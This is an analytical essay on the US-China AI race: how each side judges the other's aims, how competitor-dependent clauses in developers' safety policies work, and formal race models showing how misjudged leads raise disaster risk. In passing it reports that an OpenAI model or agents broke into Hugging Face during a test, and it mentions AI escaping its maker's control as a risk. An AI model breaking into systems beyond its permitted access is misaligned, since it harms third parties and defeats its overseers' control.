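American companies have been telling officials for years about a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes these efforts, drawing on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and two others. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, faced senators in 2018 after a scandal over users' data, he warned them that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted work on facial recognition. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, called for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China. In the same period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page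 newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War".

The story supported limits on chip exports under President Biden and has supported looser regulation under Trump. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article accepts that some advocates are sincere, but argues that the story may misrepresent China's aims.

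The companies could still be right that China is racing. A company that profits from this claim would make it whether or not it was true, so the claim isn't evidence either way. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in 2018, yet Chinese companies did become serious competitors, and by 2026 Alibaba's free models had overtaken Meta's in popularity. His warning about competition proved right, but that doesn't vindicate his argument against regulation.

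Some of the claims can be checked without judging anyone's motives. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The company budgets in Chan's testimony strongly suggest the opposite, although they come from a later period and leave out government spending.

Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, is the main funder of Transformer and also supported Remler's report on the danger from Chinese AI, so funding doesn't clearly separate the two sides either. Chinese officials have their own interest in how Americans see China's AI aims, since export controls would be harder to justify if China only wanted better factories.

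### How Beijing reads American aims

Chen's article treats American AI companies as part of a hostile environment. According to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*, he named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, and accused foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to gather Chinese secrets. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, thinks Beijing approaches even safety talks as dealings with an adversary. Remler cites Chinese military commentators who argued in 2023 that Western AI systems could subtly influence users because the systems' training data is full of Western political values.

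A Chinese analyst who suspects that American companies are arms of the state can find plenty of support. Several of these companies work for the Pentagon. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the official commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold increase in military spending on AI. A Chinese official could also find a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, threatening without misreading it. The essay describes a strategy in which democracies would keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then share in the benefits of AI if they became democracies, or face a military that AI had made superior.

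But the companies and the government quarrel in ways that an arm of the state would not. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that only China was happy about. On the same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. So Trump thought a slowdown would help China, while Beijing thought the calls for one were meant to hurt China. Beijing's suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting chip exports.

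The Chinese view that US export controls are a form of containment is largely accurate, at least for the Biden years. Transformer also calls the policy containment, citing a January 2025 report by Axios. The Axios reporters had spoken privately to Biden's senior officials and concluded that every move was meant to stop China from getting to advanced AI first. This is roughly the kind of private evidence that Americans lack about Beijing's aims.

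Chinese leaders are more likely to misjudge the motive. Many of Biden's officials feared that AGI was close and would give its first owner lasting dominance. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers don't think in those terms, they would struggle to take this explanation seriously and would look for another, such as a wish to hold back China's economy. Chen lists a "development gap" among the five main risks from AI, and blames a few major players for cutting supply chains and building closed monopolies. In July, Xi similarly complained about countries that stretch national security too far. Americans who see every Chinese advance as a step towards superintelligence would be assuming that the Chinese think as they do, and Chinese officials who see every appeal to superintelligence as an excuse would be making the same assumption about Americans.

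A rival's response to measures taken out of suspicion can seem to confirm the suspicion, as in Jervis's spiral model. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese chips had 41% of it. Chan expects American export controls to speed up China's chip industry in the long run, even though they have slowed its AI laboratories for now. Americans who take China's new chip factories as proof of a race are therefore partly seeing a reaction to their own country's policy. It is uncertain how much of the expansion is a reaction, because Beijing already had ambitions for its chip industry in 2014.

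### Since the September 2026 summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up the channel for incidents. Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). In Financial Express' *US-China talks*, he describes healthy competition between the two economies as a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers. He would have had reason to say these things whatever his plans were.

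The two governments used different terms for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and calls all AI "super intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Xi had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account still called it AI. A Chinese analyst who took the American term literally could conclude that the United States was closer to superintelligence, or more single-minded about building it, than it is.

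On 10 November Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Each side would learn something about the other's abilities from this, but less about its aims, since both kinds of government in the table would want to test their models.

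The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from China's state news agency, which said Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Without an agreed text, neither side can easily show later that the other has broken the agreement.

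Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The contrast is weaker evidence of their intentions than it looks, because a country that thinks it is ahead loses more from common rules, and one that is behind may gain from rules that slow the leader. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any bargain.

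Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Officials in Beijing who already believed the United States was trying to contain China probably saw the rule as stronger evidence of American aims than the friendly words that followed.

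They may have seen more unity in it than there was. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the Commerce Department, and Bessent had publicly complained that the department was too slow to restrict exports. That same week, Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

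## How AI developers judge their rivals

Like governments, AI companies have to judge their rivals, and some have written those judgments into their safety rules. A frontier developer (a company building the most capable models of its time) may now go ahead with a risky model because of what it thinks a rival has.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic used to describe its safety policy as a promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, contains a narrower promise. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. If Anthropic has built or is about to build one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such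 a model", it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures and its own are weaker. It makes no promise to delay when a rival may be close to having such a model and may be careless about safety, which is probably the most common situation. It reasons that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quoted one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

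Clear evidence about every competitor is hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has five serious rivals and is 90% sure, separately for each, that the rival is not about to build such a model. The chance that none of them is about to do so is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. To be 90% sure about all five, Anthropic would have to be about 98% sure of each. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgment.

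Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy also had exceptions for competitors. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version allowed it to do so if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Under those rules, Anthropic needed evidence about a rival to relax its strict safeguards, whereas it now starts from looser ones and must tighten them only if it has evidence about its rivals. The new policy therefore leaves Anthropic freer to go ahead when it can't tell what its rivals have.

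Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, disliked the change at first. They came to think it was better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept, and they note that the company did not lower its existing safeguards. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic kept the clause about its lead and stated that it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

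OpenAI can see a rival's release more easily than Anthropic can see a rival's plans, but it may still misjudge how good the rival's safeguards are. Under both policies, a false alarm about a rival makes the developer less cautious. OpenAI might relax its safeguards because it wrongly thought a rival's were weak, and Anthropic might end a delay because it wrongly thought a rival had caught up.

OpenAI may not keep its clause about rivals. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter requirements in November, but it remains unclear whether the clause will stay.

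Anthropic's Dario Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for a slowdown but wrote that it would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. An American company would therefore have to know how far behind the Chinese projects are to judge how much it could slow down.

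### What a developer can see of its rivals

Benchmark scores are the most convenient evidence, but they depend on how the tester runs the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. On the same day it scored 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare across companies. A rival whose model scored 50% in the standard set-up would be about 13 points behind Astra, but would think it was about 50 points behind if it used the higher score. The higher score is still useful to a rival that wants to know what OpenAI can do with its own tools.

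Developers usually risk little by praising their own models at launch, so an admission of weakness is usually more believable. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, it acknowledged that the model trailed the best American systems by roughly three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. Such an admission rarely attracts customers, but a Chinese developer might also want to look less threatening to the US officials who decide on export controls.

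Leaks can be accurate. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed in a November post that it was holding the model back. A rival that relies on stolen material is easier to fool. Anthropic (2026) says its October 2024 security plans included planting fake model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to detect intruders and learn their methods. A thief who believed the weights were real would also be misled about Anthropic's progress.

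Hiring is visible, but a few famous moves can give the wrong impression. The heads of some leading Chinese AI teams, including the founder of Moonshot AI, returned from the United States. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. This is good evidence against a mass return, but it leaves out researchers who trained in China and never left, who make up much of DeepSeek's staff.

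A company's computing capacity limits what it can build. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it called the most important ingredient in frontier models. But a count of legal chip sales leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts also can't tell from the count what a company does with its chips, since the same ones can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Qian cites an estimate that in early 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 5% of their computing power for post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model. The same estimate projects that the share will reach 55% by late 2026. An analyst who still assumed the 2024 share would then misjudge what either company was working on.

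Models that a company keeps for its own use are the hardest to judge. Rivals learned about the hacking ability of one of OpenAI's unreleased models largely because the model helped to break into Hugging Face. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

Delays in releasing models can distort the comparison even if nobody means to hide anything. Suppose American companies release their models six months after finishing them, and Chinese companies release theirs after one month. A seven-month gap between releases would then mean a 12-month gap between completion dates.

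### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through problems step by step. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. Many people then noticed that DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million.

DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of about $5.6 million. The report stated that this covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. The total also left out wages and the cost of buying chips. Training would have taken about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million.

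Outsiders could check whether the number of hours was plausible. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek said it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

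That comes to about 330 trillion operations a second per chip over the reported hours, which is about a third of an H800's rated maximum and normal for a large training run. The check relies on DeepSeek's own token count, and it can't show what the company spent before the final run.

Many readers nonetheless compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American companies. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors feared that if good models cost so little to train, developers would need far fewer chips. Even if the cost was right, demand for chips would not necessarily fall, since cheaper AI could also attract more users and more ambitious projects. Nvidia's sales continued to grow.

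Amodei made a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. In his view, DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for much less money, roughly as the steady fall in training costs would predict. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, so he had reason to play down its achievement, but anyone could check his point about what the figure covered by reading DeepSeek's report.

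People also drew opposite conclusions about policy. Some thought DeepSeek had shown that limits on chip exports were useless. Amodei, who had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, thought DeepSeek's progress made the limits even more important. As in Jervis's examples, each side could fit the news to what it already believed.

DeepSeek then faced two accusations. According to The Cipher Brief, a US House committee on China concluded in 2025 that the company had relied at least partly on restricted American chips. That alone does not prove smuggling, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained its own model on the outputs of OpenAI's, a practice called distillation. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied copying deliberately but acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages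 containing text written by OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000, a small figure that again covered only one stage of the work. It admitted owning some Nvidia A100 chips, which were also under export controls, and using them in early experiments.

The $5.6 million is therefore a credible cost for one training run. DeepSeek's total spending, the number of restricted chips it had and how much it gained from American models all remain in dispute. This failure differed from Curveball's because DeepSeek had stated the limits of its figure, and most of the error came from readers who overlooked them.

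### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between American and Chinese models is usually estimated as the time since an American model could first do what the best Chinese model can do now. Most of the recent estimates are between six and twelve months.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, and Sasha Baker, who has the same job at OpenAI, gave their views in the summer of 2026 in the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, made its own estimate. The most recent assessment comes from an essay Amodei published on 30 November, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

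| Estimate by | Chinese models behind by | If they could not learn from American ones |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments cited by The Cipher Brief | 3–6 months | – |
| Epoch AI, a research group, cited by The Cipher Brief | About 7 months | – |
| Chhabra (Anthropic) | 6–9 months | About 18 months |
| Baker (OpenAI) | About 6 months | – |
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | 13–14 months |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 6–12 months | – |

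The estimates are less independent than they look, because most of them probably rest on the same few benchmarks and all depend heavily on models the public can use. Their agreement should add only a little confidence, like agreement among several reports from one informant.

Chhabra and Baker differ most on how far behind China would be without American help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic wants Washington to act against distillation, so it has an interest in a high estimate of that gap. Chhabra thinks distillation can't take a developer to the frontier and that computing power still matters. "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen," he said. Baker, who is also worried about distillation, thinks Chinese researchers would have very capable models without it. Each American company sees only the copying that happens on its own service, so neither can measure the total.

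It is also unclear how much a lead of a few months matters. Chhabra thinks a lead of six to nine months matters a good deal in hacking, where a model that finds new flaws is useful immediately. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless for armed forces, which take years to turn a new technology into a battlefield advantage.

### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei wants to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them room to slow down. His argument is sound if Chinese developers would keep going at the same speed. An American company with a seven-month lead could then spend four extra months on safety and stay ahead, but not twelve.

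Qian replied in December 2026 that this could become a reason never to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and in practice they seemed to think a bigger lead was always better. She calls the worry about China "less of a capability problem than a psychological one". She thinks many Americans never got over the shock of DeepSeek, and that they still suspect China has some hidden advantage even though they see that Chinese models are behind.

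Qian examines several of China's supposed advantages and argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power does not help a developer that lacks advanced chips. She also thinks most Chinese and American developers start from much the same data, although Chinese companies are said to have more. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and companies such as the owner of WeChat keep outsiders from accessing what their users write.

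Her evidence weakens the claim that China is about to leap ahead, but it does not show that Amodei's argument comes from anxiety, since he gives a practical reason for wanting a lead. That reason should come with an estimate of how big the lead must be. If the lead is meant to buy time, it only needs to cover the necessary safety work plus a margin for misjudging China. Without an estimate of that time, an official who wants to delay regulation can always ask for a bigger lead first, which is what Qian fears.

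A slowdown might also reduce the American lead by less than Amodei's argument implies, because Chinese developers learn from American models. The ChinaTalk article compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers go about six months without new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change.

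Limits on computing power would set the Americans back more, but perhaps less than people expect. If a year of progress requires four times as much computing power, and nothing else matters, a company that gave up half of its capacity would fall back by six months, because a fourfold increase is two doublings. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. That conclusion is less certain if the Chinese can steal unreleased models or learn the methods behind them.

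Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making superintelligent AI safe will require a slowdown of many years. He thinks this is longer than any lead the United States could realistically get, so it will probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. That last step depends on judging Beijing's intentions, which the public evidence does not settle.

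Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. Amodei announced in his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had put off training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. The delay of at least six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. But the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the same six weeks would use up nearly half of that lead.

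## Whether accurate knowledge of a rival slows a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, which presented the first formal model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that the danger tends to grow as competitors learn more about each other, and even about themselves. This is surprising because a company that overestimates its competitors has a reason to hurry, so better information about them ought to slow it down.

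### Two teams and one prize

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides who wins, and when μ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners on safety.

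Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. For two bitter rivals (e = 1), their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% (1/3) | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% (5/12) | 23% |

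The middle column shows how each kind of knowledge works. If neither team knows anything and both are fully safe, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about five percentage points. But it also runs a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels that gain, so both teams stay safe.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weaker teams cut more corners because they are less likely to win and so have less to lose by it. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

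When both capabilities are public, only the lead matters. A rival that drops every precaution has a score equal to its capability. At e = 1 the leader can therefore give up its whole lead for safety and still match that score, but no more. Two strong teams that learn they are level will both be reckless, although either would have been careful if it had known only its own strength. The average lead is 2/3, which would again give a risk of 1/3 if all of it could be turned into safety. But complete safety lowers a team's score by only 1, so any lead beyond that adds no safety, and the risk rises to 5/12.

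With less enmity, the leader can maintain a higher level of safety than its lead alone would allow. The trailing team prefers a rival's safe AI to a disaster, so it won't cut safety as far to win. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 at e = 1 and 0.4 at e = 0.5.

Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. The number of teams also affects the risk, which is at least 60% with five bitter rivals and μ = 2, whatever the teams know.

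In the safest case, a team doesn't know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It is less plausible for companies that can now test their models against their competitors' every few weeks.

### When luck also matters

In this model the higher score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part:

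chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0, each team is equally likely to win regardless of score. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20.

Luck makes the most difference to teams that know they are level. In the original model, two equally capable and bitter rivals take no precautions. Under the new rule, they have little reason to cut corners when doing so barely improves their odds. The equations give each team a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1, so both are completely safe if m is 2 or less, half safe at m = 4, and only a tenth safe at m = 20.

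Publishing capabilities therefore makes teams compete less if they discover they are far apart, but more recklessly if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6, because below that the benefit to unequal teams outweighs the harm to equal ones. They also confirmed that teams ignorant of their own capabilities are never in more danger than teams that know them privately.

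In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which fits their version of the model but not the original. They also warned readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own.

A race can become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing on nuclear fission. By 1942 the Americans and British knew much better what a bomb required and had reason to think that extra effort would bring it sooner. If AI follows the same course, sharing information about capabilities would be safest early on and most dangerous near the end, which is when governments are likely to want it most. Nobody knows how to measure decisiveness,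 m, for AI, and a developer that wrongly believes the finish is near will behave as if m were high.

In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can do harm. The risk is higher in these races because each team bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This version fits AI better, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any team had won the race.

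### A leader that misjudges its lead

The teams in these models may lack information, but nobody has misled them. The first model's formula can be extended to a leader with a false belief about its rival. Armstrong and colleagues did not make this extension or produce the numbers below.

The two teams are bitter rivals (e = 1). The leader chooses its level of safety based on the lead it thinks it has, while the rival knows both the true lead and what the leader believes.

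| True lead | Lead the leader believes in | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Rival | Just under 0.1 | About 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Rival | Just under 0.6 | About 40% |

A leader that underestimates its lead gives up precautions it could have kept and still won. If its true lead is 0.8 but it believes the lead is 0.2, it wins by far more than it needed to and quadruples the risk of disaster. This is a pure false alarm, because the rival has done nothing.

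A leader that overestimates its lead loses the race. If it believes its lead is 0.8 when it is only 0.2, it takes 0.6 more in precautions than its lead allows. The rival can then take almost 0.6 in precautions and still come first. The risk falls from 80% to about 40%, which benefits bystanders but not the deceived leader.

Mild overconfidence is worse for everyone except the rival. A leader that mistakes a lead of 0.2 for one of 0.3 lets the rival win with hardly any precautions, and the risk of disaster rises to about 90%. Overconfidence reduces the risk only when the leader thinks its lead is more than twice its actual size. These results also depend on the rival knowing about the leader's mistake. A rival that thought the leader was well informed would expect to lose anyway and so take no precautions. It would then win unexpectedly, and disaster would be certain.

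A team that is behind therefore gains from looking further behind than it is, and loses by boasting. At e = 0.5, a leader that knows its lead is 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the rival's expected value is half that, or 0.4. If the rival convinces the leader by boasting that the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the rival's expected value falls to 0.1. A state that boasts about its weapons must want something that the model leaves out, such as concessions.

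### Whether the rival is racing at all

All these examples are about capabilities, and in each of them both teams are certainately racing. Governments that worry about superintelligence may be less sure whether the other side is trying to build it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that well-informed states would face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back and races only if it believes the other will. They reason that a technology powerful enough to overcome a nuclear-armed state could also provoke a war or escape its maker's control.

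In a trust dilemma, a state's choice depends on what it believes about its rival's intentions. For example, each state might value a shared pause at 10, racing alone at 8, racing together at 4 and pausing while the other races at 0. It should then pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. A state that is 60% confident of this will race, and one that is 70% confident will pause, so one planted report could change either state's decision. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, a state would race whatever it believed, and accurate knowledge of its rival would not change its decision.

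*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, presents a model in which accurate knowledge of a rival can slow a race under some conditions but not others. When two countries are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, they both race even if they understand each other perfectly. If they fear a catastrophe more, trust can be enough for both to pause. In an intermediate case, the leader prefers to pause but the country behind sees a chance to overtake it, so proof that the leader had paused would not persuade that country to do the same.

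Roussel and colleagues also found that moderate uncertainty about the technology widens the range of conditions in which a pause makes sense, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. This agrees with what Emery-Xu and colleagues found about luck. The exact boundaries of that range depend on assumed values, including a 15% risk of catastrophe for a country that races, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

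### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and always earned more. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level.

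Unsafe choices added to the risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. People often chose Unsafe even though, in the 90% version, two players who always did so could expect fewer than seven points each, compared with about 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held up. Players were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a test of their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The result about falling behind comes from analyses the researchers devised afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each extra step a player was behind. This was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant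 in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were slightly lower for those further behind.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that neither result proves cause and effect, so their title claims more than the data can support. If AI developers behave like these players, a false report that a competitor has cut corners on safety could do more harm than a false report that it is ahead. Several developers' safety rules already take competitors' safeguards into account.

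The experiment can't show whether secrecy would have been safer, because both players always saw each other's progress. The unsafe player also bore the whole risk, whereas in the models a disaster harms everyone.

### The bomb Germany did not build

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence on their work and assumed they knew what the Americans knew. At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take too long and cost too much to be useful in the war, and kept their research small.

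By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic project was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while some reports still suggested otherwise. Bayes' rule can justify his caution. Suppose he thought a serious German programme was 30% likely and that British spies would have found signs of one 80% of the time. Their failure to find any should have cut his estimate to about 8%. But if missing a German bomb would be 99 times as harmful as preparing for one that didn't exist, he should have kept preparing until the estimate fell below 1%.

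In November 1944 an American scientific mission following the Allied armies through Europe concluded from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. It confirmed this in Germany the next spring. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

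The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project when it became clear that there was no German bomb. According to *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995), his superiors did not allow him to discuss the decision with his colleagues. Makhijani gives several reasons why the others carried on. By then the project had taken an enormous share of scarce wartime resources, and officials feared what Congress would do if it produced nothing. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who oversaw war production, warned President Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Many of the scientists also wanted to find out whether the bomb would work.

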